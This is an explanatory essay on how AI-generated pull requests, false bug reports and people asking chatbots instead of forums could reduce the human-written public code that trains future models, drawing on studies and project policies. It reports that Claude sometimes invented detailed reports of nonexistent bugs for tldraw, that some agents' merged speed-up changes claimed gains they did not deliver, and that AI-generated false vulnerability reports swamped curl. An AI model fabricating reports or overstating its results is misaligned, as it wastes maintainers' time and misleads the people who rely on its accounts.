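# Could AI-generated contributions shrink the public code that future models learn from?

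## How public code feeds models and how the supply could shrink

Public code is source code that anyone can read online, whatever its licence and whether or not outsiders may contribute to it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learned to program largely from this code and from the technical discussion around it, most of which people published for free. The models now write a lot of code, and their users send some of it back to the projects the models learned from. Many of the people who run those projects, often as volunteers, complain of AI slop, meaning low-value machine-generated submissions that someone must spend time checking and rejecting. Programmers also now ask AI tools questions they once asked each other in public. Later models could have less human work to learn from, with more machine output mixed into it.

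### How an open-source project works

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a set of files with a record of every change made to them. Many of the best-known repositories are on GitHub, Microsoft's hosting site. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature can open an issue, a public discussion thread in the repository. A user who would rather write the change themselves makes a fork (a copy of the repository under their own account), edits it, and opens a pull request, which proposes the changes to the original project (GitHub, *Pull requests documentation*).

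A maintainer, someone with the right to accept or reject changes, reviews the pull request. The maintainer and the contributor may go through several rounds of comments on individual lines and revisions before the maintainer merges the change into the project or rejects it. The merge ratio is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge.

Review is slow because a fix that works can still be a bad one, and whoever merges it becomes responsible for it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer also has to judge whether the change fits the project's overall design, whether tests cover it and whether anyone will be able to maintain it later.

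Projects also find their next maintainers this way. In what researchers call the "onion model", people move inward from passive user to active user, then to patch contributor, and in a few cases to core developer. The maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, call review tedious but rewarding, since the newcomer they teach today may be reviewing other people's code in a few years. They find it much harder to give up their free time for feedback that goes straight into a chatbot, since it trains nobody to become a reviewer.

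For a long time, the effort of contributing limited how many submissions were waiting for review. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the era of mailing lists, when a contributor had to subscribe, learn the local customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This kept out some people with good ideas, and the pull request made contributing much easier for them. A person with an AI tool can now produce a pull request in seconds.

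### What model developers take

A training corpus is the collection of text and code on which a developer trains a model. Many developers say little about theirs, but *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step how BigCode, an open research collaboration, assembled The Stack v2 for its StarCoder2 models. The corpus dates from February 2024 and its source files from September 2023, so it predates most of the trouble with AI-generated contributions. It still gives a good picture of which parts of the open-source world end up in training data.

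Most of it is plain source files. Lozhkov and colleagues took them from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and kept only the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch. They left out code under commercial licences and under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They also removed duplicates and files that bore the marks of automatic generation. The largest version holds 775 billion tokens of source code in 619 programming languages, out of 913 billion tokens in all. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and developers measure training text in tokens.)

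Discussion around the code makes up much less of the corpus than the code itself, at about 4.5 per cent. Pull requests, with their review comments, account for 19.5 billion tokens, issues for 11 billion, and questions and answers from the site Stack Overflow for 10 billion. This discussion is also the most heavily filtered part of the corpus. Lozhkov and colleagues kept 3.3 million of roughly 300 million pull requests, after dropping those opened by bots and those that nobody had approved or merged, and keeping only some of those from the busiest projects. They dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers and treated the number of people in an issue thread as a sign of its quality.

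Newer corpora are bigger. The AI company Reflection released its Beam model in November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that code made up 35 per cent of the text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. That code amounts to 3.6 trillion distinct tokens, including web pages about programming, and the model trained on it 2.3 times on average.

Token counts understate the value of the conversation, though, because a pull request shows how to turn a broken program into a working one and usually includes the reason for the change. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests and kept about 3 million. They discarded any that had been neither approved nor merged, a quarter of the collection, so maintainers' decisions served as a ready-made quality label. Many descriptions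 did little more than name the issue being fixed, so the researchers added the issue's text. They trained a model on 2 million of these examples and then on a smaller set of worked repairs. On two versions of SWE-bench, a test made up of real GitHub issues, it solved 12 to 14 percentage points more of the problems than the standard model they compared it with.

Whole repositories are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned pull requests into practice tasks. The issue states the problem, the contributor's change is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are used to check the model's solution. An AI agent builds a working copy of the project and writes a checking script, which is accepted only if it fails on the old code, passes on the repaired code, and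 runs the program instead of searching its text for the expected lines. *SWE-Universe* produced 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests made from 2021 to 2025, and the tasks cover more than 52,000 repositories. A maintainer who files an issue and then fixes it, with tests, provides the same raw material as an outside contributor.

### The feared loop

The worry about submissions is a chain of six claims:

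1. AI makes submissions cheap to produce.
2. Review stays as costly as it was.
3. Maintainers close their projects to outsiders, or burn out and leave.
4. People publish less human work.
5. Machine output makes up more of what remains.
6. Models that train on the result suffer, which could include model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

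GitHub and the Godot maintainers both report that contributions now take little effort to write but a lot to review, and some maintainers have certainly restricted outside contributions as a result. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, announced that the drawing tool tldraw would automatically close outside pull requests after an influx of poor AI-generated ones. It is much less certain that such restrictions lead people to publish less code.

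On 18 June 2026, Documenso, which makes software for signing documents electronically, stopped merging pull requests from anyone outside a small trusted group. Its *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) gives security as the reason (attackers had been slipping malicious code into other projects) and does not mention AI slop. Anyone may still read, run or fork the code, and the company still wants issues, preferably detailed ones. The source files are therefore just as available for training corpora as before, but the change eliminates the review threads that outside pull requests would have produced, along with the chance that outsiders might learn enough from them to become maintainers.

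This arrangement is not new. The project behind SQLite, a widely used database engine, describes it as open-source but not open-contribution. Anyone may copy the code, but for legal reasons the project refuses patches from people who have not signed an affidavit.

Closing projects to outside contributions could still reduce the supply of public code files in the long run, because fewer people would become maintainers. When Kling closed the Ladybird web browser to public pull requests, he remarked in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (2026) that many of its maintainers had started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Afroz and colleagues expect closed projects to decline slowly as maintainers leave and nobody replaces them. That decline would take years to appear in counts of published code.

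When corpus builders keep only merged pull requests, the slop that maintainers reject hardly enters that part of the training data, so it does harm mainly by using up maintainers' time. Source files can enter the training data without any such review. The Stack v2 drew on GitHub repositories in general, and nobody has to approve what people put in their own. Publishing a machine-written program there can add to the machine-written code in the training data without taking any maintainer's time, and filters may miss it because they look for signs such as the phrase "auto-generated" near the top of a file. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) gives code repositories heavily diluted with machine-written content as one example of how a shared archive can decline. Reducing the number of AI-generated pull requests would do little to prevent this dilution.

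### What "shrink" can mean

The stock is all the public code that exists, as distinct from the flow, which is what people add in a given period.

The stock falls when owners delete a repository or make it private, though an archive like Software Heritage may still hold a copy. Licences, technical barriers or a price can also keep model developers from using code that stays online, which reduces access without shrinking the stock. Owners could ask to have their code left out of The Stack v2, and the requests that arrived before the deadline removed 22,066 source files from a collection of hundreds of millions.

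The flow falls when people publish less new code, but raw counts are currently rising. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* puts merged pull requests at about 25 million a month in January 2023 and above 90 million in 2026. Those figures do not separate human work from machine work, and the human share can shrink as the total grows, even if people write as much as before.

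A project's discussion can disappear from public view while its code stays public. Since February 2026, maintainers on GitHub have been able to turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones and their review threads (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*, the hidden threads come back if the project turns the feature on again. Maintainers can instead let only collaborators (people with write access) open new pull requests, which leaves the old threads visible. In June, GitHub (2026) added a similar restriction for issues, so a project can now limit who files bug reports as well as who submits code.

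New public code matters even when the existing stock is healthy, because programming knowledge goes out of date as languages and libraries change. A model trained only on old code will produce outdated answers.

### Unwanted submissions and diversion

Suppose a programmer finds a bug in a library and asks an AI tool about it. She may send the tool's fix to the project without understanding it, and unwanted submissions like this give maintainers too much to read. Or she may apply the fix on her own machine and tell nobody. The second case is an example of diversion, in which people use an AI tool where they would once have asked, read or reported in public. Diversion leaves less in the public record even when maintainers receive no unwanted submissions, so limiting pull requests does not bring back the missing questions.

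Diversion can also reinforce itself. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes people who stop contributing to forums once an AI tool answers them immediately, which leaves models facing "data starvation", and the models' declining quality then discourages participation further. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) uses a small mathematical model in which the decline eventually stops. Facts go out of date at a steady rate. A person can find out a fact themselves, which takes effort *c* and always gives the right answer, or ask the current AI model, which takes almost none and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If a right answer is worth 1, finding out yields 1 − *c* and asking yields *a*. While *a* is larger than 1 − *c*, people ask, fewer of them write down anything new, and the next AI model is more out of date. Once *a* drops below 1 − *c*, people go back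 to finding things out themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at *a* = 1 − *c*, which is 70 per cent when *c* is 0.3. This level depends on how much effort it takes to do without the AI, and more data or a better architecture does not raise it. The result comes from theory and simulation, with no trained models or real users, and it assumes that people can tell how reliable the AI is.

Since the claims concern different things, no one kind of study can settle them all.

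| Claim | What can test it | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions rise and fewer get in | Pull-request records, set against a forecast from earlier years | Anything else that changed in the same year looks like an effect of AI |
| Review wears maintainers out and they close projects | Surveys, interviews, written policies | The angriest people are the likeliest to answer, and a closure can have other reasons |
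| People ask AI instead of each other | Comparisons between communities before and after an AI tool arrives | The communities may differ in other ways |
| People publish less, or machines write more of it | Counts of new code, with estimates of who wrote it | Machine-written code is hard to recognise |
| Later models suffer | Experiments that train models on known mixtures | Developers may filter their data better than the experimenters do |

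Afroz and colleagues used the forecasting method. They fitted a statistical model to weekly figures from 294 popular projects for 2023 and 2024, then used it to forecast 2025. They treated the forecast as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and attributed the difference between it and the actual figures to AI. They had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so their estimate depends on the assumption that 2025 would otherwise have continued the pattern of the previous two years.

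Studies of diversion can sometimes better separate the effect of AI tools from other causes, because the tools did not affect every community equally. *Good Question!* (2026) reviews research showing that Stack Overflow's activity fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, while programming communities on Reddit, where social ties are stronger, showed no comparable drop. If the cause had been a general loss of interest in talking about code, activity should have fallen on both sites.

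## What pull-request records show

A pull request carries no reliable sign of whether AI wrote it, so researchers have had to find other ways to study AI contributions. Afroz and colleagues compared the number of pull requests in 2025 with their forecast. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only those that maintainers had labelled as slop. Other researchers compared human pull requests with those openly written by coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own).

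### The forecast for 2025

Afroz and colleagues drew their sample from a directory of projects that advertise tasks for newcomers. They kept projects with at least 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and at least 100 contributions a year, and dropped any that had been inactive for more than six months. That left 294 projects, including Kubernetes, Elasticsearch and Grafana. From January 2023 to December 2025, the 294 projects received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from about 357,000 people, not counting accounts whose names marked them as bots.

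The researchers added up the figures by week, with busier projects weighing more. They then fitted a Bayesian structural time series, a model that treats each weekly figure as a slowly drifting level plus noise. In its simplest form, the model is

*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ and *μ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ*ₜ + *η*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ is the number of pull requests in week *t*, *μ*ₜ is the underlying level, *ε*ₜ is that week's noise and *η*ₜ is the small step by which the level drifts. The figures for 2023 and 2024 determine how high the level is and how large the noise and the drift tend to be. The model then runs forward through 2025 many times without using any data from that year, which produces a range of plausible values for every week. The middle of that range is the counterfactual. If the actual figures lie outside almost all the simulated paths, ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation.

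Afroz and colleagues did this for all contributors together, then separately for one-time contributors, who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, and recurring contributors, who had submitted more.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.80%) | +497 (+6.91%) | +25 (+5.84%) |
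| Merge ratio | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues per week | −431 (−8.12%) | −453 (−12.40%) | +58 (+4.00%) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

Every figure except the rise in issues from one-time contributors passed the researchers' threshold of 95 per cent probability.

About 497 of the 520 extra pull requests a week came from recurring contributors and only about 25 from one-time contributors. On average, each of the 294 projects received one extra pull request from a one-time contributor about every twelve weeks. This suggests that strangers were not flooding projects with submissions, at least in 2025. Some of the other 497 could still be slop, because anyone who sends a project two careless pull requests counts as recurring.

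One-time contributors' merge ratio fell from about a half to about two-fifths, judging by the published figures. They submitted 5.84 per cent more pull requests than forecast, but their merge ratio was 18.18 per cent lower, so projects merged about 13 per cent fewer than forecast.

The merge ratio fell by only 1.06 per cent overall, which is odd because it fell further in both groups. A shift in the mix of contributors doesn't explain this, because one-time contributors sent about one pull request in eighteen both in the forecast and in reality. The overall ratio should therefore have fallen by 3 or 4 per cent. The mismatch may arise because Afroz and colleagues fitted a separate model to each series, and separate forecasts need not be consistent with each other. With either figure, the merge ratio fell by less than submissions rose, so the projects merged roughly 3 to 6 per cent more pull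 requests than forecast, which increased the supply of code.

### What else could have moved the figures

One project, Kibana, accounts for about a fifth to a third of the rise. Kibana, a data dashboard made by the company Elastic, received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Afroz and colleagues use it to illustrate the burden. Its increase of 181 a week over 2024 is equal to about a third of the 520, but the 520 is measured against a forecast, not the previous year. If Kibana had grown by another 20 per cent, as it did in 2024, it would have reached about 437 a week, and its excess would be 108, or about a fifth of the total. The other 293 projects therefore share an excess of 340 to 410 a week, a little more than one each. Elastic's own engineers may also have sent many of Kibana's extra pull requests, perhaps with AI tools that made them more productive.

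Afroz and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating their analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. If 2024 was an ordinary year, the test should have found no effect. It found no significant effect on the total number of pull requests or the overall merge ratio, but it did find one on issues. Something was therefore already changing how people used issues before 2025, and the researchers interpret those results cautiously. Diversion would reduce the number of issues, but the failed placebo test makes the 8.12 per cent fall poor evidence of diversion. Issue numbers also rebounded sharply late in 2025.

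Passing the placebo test is only moderately reassuring for pull requests. The test was based on a single year of data, so it could have detected only a large deviation. It also covered only the combined figures for all contributors, so the paper's most striking result, the 18.18 per cent fall for one-time contributors, had no placebo test.

Some evidence suggests that the share of newcomers' pull requests that were merged had begun to fall before 2025. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) studied popular projects that label some issues as suitable for beginners. They followed 1,117 pull requests in which someone tried to resolve such an issue with their first submission to the project. Maintainers merged 61.9 per cent of these in the year to June 2023, 48.5 per cent in the following year and 42.2 per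 cent in the year to June 2025. Two-thirds of the fall came before July 2024. If one-time contributors in the 294 projects had a similar history, comparing 2025 with a forecast that held the late-2024 level constant would count part of an older decline as an effect of 2025.

AI's effect could also be larger than the forecast suggests, because AI may already have been lowering the merge ratio in 2023 and 2024, which serve as a baseline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Hoshikawa and colleagues found that newcomers' descriptions of their changes became longer from January 2023, which is consistent with people using ChatGPT to write them. But AI cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because the merge rate for new features stayed at about 54 per cent throughout, while the rate for bug fixes dropped from 83.5 per cent in the second year to 45.9 per cent in the fourth.

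Neither research team could observe who had used AI, and Afroz and colleagues had no control group to separate the effect of AI from that of, say, GitHub's growth. Their results show that 2025 was unusual for these projects and that people submitting only once fared badly, but not how much of either was due to AI.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin and colleagues looked for explicit accusations of AI slop rather than making forecasts. They searched 10,000 popular, mature and active GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, since some maintainers rename a pull request before closing it. They also searched for labels such as "slop", "ai-spam" and "rejected ai". The searches found 1,959 pull requests. One of the researchers read them all and removed 173 false hits, such as those where the word meant something else, leaving 1,786.

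The earliest dates from July 2024. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. The monthly count then rose steeply to a peak of 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month covered.

The upturn in mid-2025 supports what Afroz and colleagues found, but less strongly than Raskin and colleagues claim when they call it confirmation. The great majority of the flagged pull requests date from 2026, after Afroz and colleagues' data end. Afroz and colleagues also chose January 2025 as their dividing line before running the analysis, partly because maintainers were complaining that year, so the date of the turning point is not a result of their model.

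The flagged pull requests were in only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and half of those had fewer than five each. About 42 per cent were in two projects. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. Most of the 1,074 authors had a single flagged pull request, though one had 52.

Maintainers or their bots closed 97.9 per cent of these pull requests without merging them, in a median time of about six and a half hours, and merged only 11, or 0.6 per cent. The collection probably understates how often slop is merged, because a maintainer who has decided to merge a change has little reason to call it slop. The median pull request in the collection had one commit (a saved set of changes) and touched two files. The medians were the same in a study of 166,884 pull requests published in 2014, long before AI coding tools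 existed, and 84.73 per cent of those were merged. A filter based on size alone would therefore miss most slop.

Only 13.9 per cent of the authors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked, so a count that relied on disclosure would have missed most of this collection. Many may not have been required to disclose, since Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in only 118 of 1,000 popular repositories, and only about half of those policies required disclosure.

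Maintainers gave no reason for rejecting 439 of the pull requests, 339 of which were in Transformers and Click. When they did explain, they cited a breach of the project's AI policy 141 times, changes that made no sense 122 times, and only that the work looked AI-generated 117 times. Other complaints were more specific, such as a duplicate of an open pull request or a broken build. Rejecting a pull request without explanation saves the maintainer time, but it gives the newcomer nothing to learn from and leaves no explanation in the public record.

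The count of 1,786 is a lower bound on the amount of slop. The search could find only projects that used this vocabulary in titles or labels. It would miss a bad pull request that a maintainer closed without comment or complained about only in a comment. Seven of the pull requests disappeared from GitHub between the data collection and the researchers' close reading, and others had presumably disappeared before the data was collected. Projects that have closed to contributions also have no new pull requests to label.

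There are also errors in the opposite direction, because maintainers can mistake a beginner's clumsy work for AI output. Only 4.1 per cent of authors protested, but some who didn't may also have been wrongly accused. The growth over time is even harder to interpret than the total. "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period, so part of the rise may come from maintainers using a new name for contributions they had long been rejecting. The levelling off in the summer of 2026 is just as ambiguous, because GitHub was giving projects new ways to limit pull requests.

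These records suggest that the problem is severe in a few places but doesn't show up in most. Even at the peak, the search found 342 flagged pull requests a month across 10,000 repositories. The data don't rule out a true number many times higher, but they provide no evidence for one.

### How pull requests by agents fare

Agents often leave marks, such as a dedicated account or a characteristic signature, that let researchers identify their work directly. Most studies of these agents use AIDev, a dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The first version contained 456,535 pull requests linked to five agents, and later versions are larger. AIDev does not include code that people copy from a chatbot and submit under their own names, which is probably how a good deal of slop arrives.

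Acceptance rates vary widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, a merge ratio of 61 per cent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives a rejection rate of 46 per cent for bug fixes by four of the agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex and 45 per cent for GitHub's Copilot. An earlier study, cited in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), found that projects merged 83.8 per cent of agent-assisted pull requests, and more than half of those merged were unchanged.

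Much of this variation has to do with who is using the agent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Project owners and members were responsible for 43.8 per cent of the agent pull requests and 27.8 per cent of the human ones. Outsiders with no formal connection to the project were responsible for only 3.7 per cent of the agent pull requests, though Russo could not identify the person behind another fifth. Acceptance rates for agents therefore mostly reflect developers using AI on projects where they already have some standing, and are poor evidence about strangers' submissions.

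Comparisons with human work also need care. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five repositories. Nearly all the ag
pull requests came from an agent called Devin. Overall, 41 per cent of the agent pull requests were merged, against 80 per cent of the human ones, but many of the human authors had the right to merge their own work and did so without anyone's approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39 per cent for agents and 35 per cent for humans. Pull requests that a second person had approved were almost always merged, whether an agent or a human had written them.

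Two pull requests from the crewAI project suggest that the code does not always explain the difference. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. An AI reviewer commented, but no person approved the change, and the pull request lapsed after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

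Even so, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier research finding that pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were merged less often than human ones by the same authors in the same projects. Across agents, larger changes did worse.

### Whether AI-written work costs more to review

Pull-request records contain timestamps and comments, but not how long a maintainer spent reading. A pull request that stays open for a week may have received only five minutes of attention. The evidence is therefore limited, but it does not show that agents' pull requests receive more human attention than others, and if anything they receive less.

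*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, the agents' were somewhat more likely to get a review (71 against 65 per cent), but AI tools wrote many of the reviews. A person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the pull requests in each group. Leaving aside commands to AI tools and other automation, human reviewers wrote only about 0.43 comments for each agent pull request, against 0.74 for each human one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests spent less time in review and drew fewer comments for each line changed.

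This could mean that the changes were routine and the developer who launched the agent checked them before submitting, or that nobody looked very hard. Russo found that 9.6 per cent of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 per cent of human ones. Either explanation fits insiders using agents on their own projects. But a maintainer who receives a stranger's pull request cannot assume that anyone has read it, and these averages do little to describe that situation.

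AI can also do some of the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to a person. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it at different times after February 2025 with maintainers who had not yet started. Unlike the forecast for 2025, this comparison accounts for changes that affected everyone on GitHub in the same month.

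After adopting the tool, a maintainer handled about 10 per cent more pull requests a month, and each request drew about 14 per cent more review comments. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were programs following fixed rules, so their growth does not measure AI slop. At any given moment, a human pull request that the tool had reviewed was about 4 per cent more likely to be merged than one it had not. Among bots' pull requests, those the tool had reviewed were about 21 per cent less likely to be merged than those it had not.

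Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool speeds up review but increases the total burden, because easier review attracts more submissions. This is plausible, but maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period.

Light review matters more because merged changes are not reliably good. Qi and colleagues ran the code before and after 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered an improvement that met the researchers' criterion, three fell short of what was claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in cases the accompanying tests didn't cover. The researchers chose changes that were practical to run, so the failure rate may be higher than in agents' work generally, but it is still a concern for anyone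 who builds a training corpus from pull requests and treats a merge as proof of quality.

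## How maintainers have responded: surveys, interviews and closed projects

Pull-request records can show that a project merged less of the work strangers submitted, but not why or how tired its maintainers were. So Afroz and colleagues also read what maintainers had written about AI contributions, interviewed some of them and surveyed a larger group. Several projects have published their reasons for restricting contributions.

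### What maintainers complain about

Afroz and colleagues gathered 12 posts from open-source blogs, 24 Reddit threads with 334 comments, and 13 threads with 119 emails from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers. They sorted the relevant passages into six themes. The largest, with 77 passages, was the volume of submissions. Another 35 passages concerned work that looks plausible but is poor, 33 described projects closing channels or restricting newcomers, and 22 concerned people who submit once and vanish. The last two themes had 19 passages each: exhaustion among maintainers and mentors, and incentives to submit, such as bounties and the activity charts on GitHub profiles. Some commenters blamed a hard job market, in which people pad those profiles to impress employers.

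The mentors complained that AI hides the mistakes that used to show reviewers what a beginner had misunderstood. One mentor felt they were doing "free work for robots to validate their code". Another reported that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout.

These counts don't measure how common the problem is. The researchers searched the blogs and Reddit for phrases such as "AI-generated pull requests" and "low-quality contributions", which satisfied maintainers have little reason to use. They read five years of the mailing list in full, but kept only the threads about AI-assisted contributions. They acknowledge that the most vocal and worst-affected people may be overrepresented.

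### What they say they would do about it

The researchers then interviewed 11 maintainers for 45 to 60 minutes each, finding them through their own contacts and referrals. They asked about "AI-assisted contributions" in neutral terms and heard no new kinds of answer after the eighth interview. They drew up 11 remedies from the interviews and asked a wider group of open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. Of the 336 people who replied, 229 gave valid answers.

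| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks that run before review | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags without reviewing them | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for the contributor's plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
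| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions, for instance from new accounts | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before, or instead of, the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

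The percentages measure intentions, not what projects have done. Support generally falls as effort rises, but more people would make contributors show that they understand their code than would require disclosure, even though disclosure takes less work. They may doubt that contributors would disclose honestly, and one interviewee said that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs".

Afroz and colleagues warn that these low-effort defences reduce the workload at once but may most affect the rough first attempts that projects used to welcome from beginners. The resulting shortage of maintainers would appear only years later. They compare closing a project to defending a website against a flood of traffic by switching it off. They would rather projects filter contributions, for example by asking newcomers why a change is needed and what alternatives they tried.

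The survey is weak evidence that projects are heading for this danger, though the danger is real. Respondents could not support or reject closing a project to outsiders, because that was not among the 11 remedies. The most popular choice, stricter automated checks, leaves a project open to anyone whose code passes and gives beginners quick feedback. Closing red-flagged submissions unread is harsher, but the red flags were problems such as drastic rewrites and changes to far too many files, which a careful beginner can avoid. The researchers did not follow people whose submissions were turned away, so they cannot say how many would otherwise have become maintainers.

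### Projects that restricted outside code

Ruiz closed tldraw to outside pull requests in January 2026, although he writes code with AI and expects his team to do the same. The outside pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and the team had merged some of them before he noticed that the contributors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes without signing the contributor agreement, and had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of other projects.

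Some of the trouble began with Ruiz's own script, which asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn his hurried notes about bugs into full issues. When a note was too vague, Claude sometimes wrote what looked like a careful report of a bug that didn't exist, and outsiders' AI tools then wrote fixes for it. Ruiz points out that in the past, a careless issue looked careless, and nobody would have spent hours trying to solve it.

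Ruiz also argues that even good outside code saves a team very little if AI makes code easy to write, because the hard part of a change is understanding the problem and agreeing on a design. Someone still has to review the code, and he suspects that its value is now "probably less than zero". If he is right, better AI could lead more projects to stop accepting outside code.

AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions* reports that users could still file issues, report bugs and join discussions, and that the closure was to last until GitHub gave projects better control over who can contribute. GitHub introduced some such controls the following month. But Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, describes tldraw as one of several projects whose maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes, a preference that new GitHub settings would not change. Since both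 tldraw's team and many of the rejected outsiders were using AI, the closure may have done little to reduce the supply of human-written public code.

Ghostty, a terminal program, vets its contributors. Afroz and colleagues report that its rules require contributors to disclose AI use and to understand what they submit. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* (February 2026) says that contributors are permanently banned for bad AI-generated code. GitHub and heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* both say the project takes pull requests by invitation, after discussion. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has also built Vouch, a system that requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for newcomers before they can take part. Only 39 per cent of the survey's respondents expected to adopt something like it. An unknown programmer can still get into such a project,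 but has to get noticed before writing any code.

Under Godot's 2026 policy, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs a maintainer's permission to add a feature or substantially reorganise existing code. Bug fixes and documentation remain open to everyone, so that beginners can learn the code and earn trust on small tasks. The policy also bans autonomous agents and "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from instructions while paying little attention to the code. Godot calls review the engine's largest bottleneck and wants reviewers to feel that their time is well spent. The policy takes little effort to apply and preserves the route from beginner to maintainer, so the trap that Afroz and colleagues describe is avoidable.

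Other projects have put conditions on AI without restricting newcomers. typescript-eslint, which makes tools for checking TypeScript code, accepts AI-assisted changes if contributors can respond to feedback without AI's help. It also asks people to write issues, comments and descriptions themselves. If they comply, the discussion will be written by people even when AI generates the code. The Django project, which makes a framework for building websites, disabled automated reviews in its repository because comments that nobody had checked were generally unhelpful, but contributors may still use AI on their own machines.

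### Vulnerability reports at curl

A vulnerability report describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The finder usually sends it privately, and someone on the project has to investigate, so a false report can take up hours even though it proposes no code. The best-documented case of a project overloaded by false reports is curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations.

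In 2019 curl began paying for security reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by curl's lead developer, Stenberg. By 2025 AI-generated reports had reduced the confirmed share from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, Stenberg tried other measures before the payments ended. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The payments ended on 31 January 2026. curl took reports on GitHub for a month and then went back to HackerOne without the rewards, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*.

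curl then stopped receiving AI slop. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were being confirmed, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money. But almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good, so better tools must also have helped. curl changed its incentives and its platform within weeks, while the models were improving, so nobody can tell from one project how much each change contributed.

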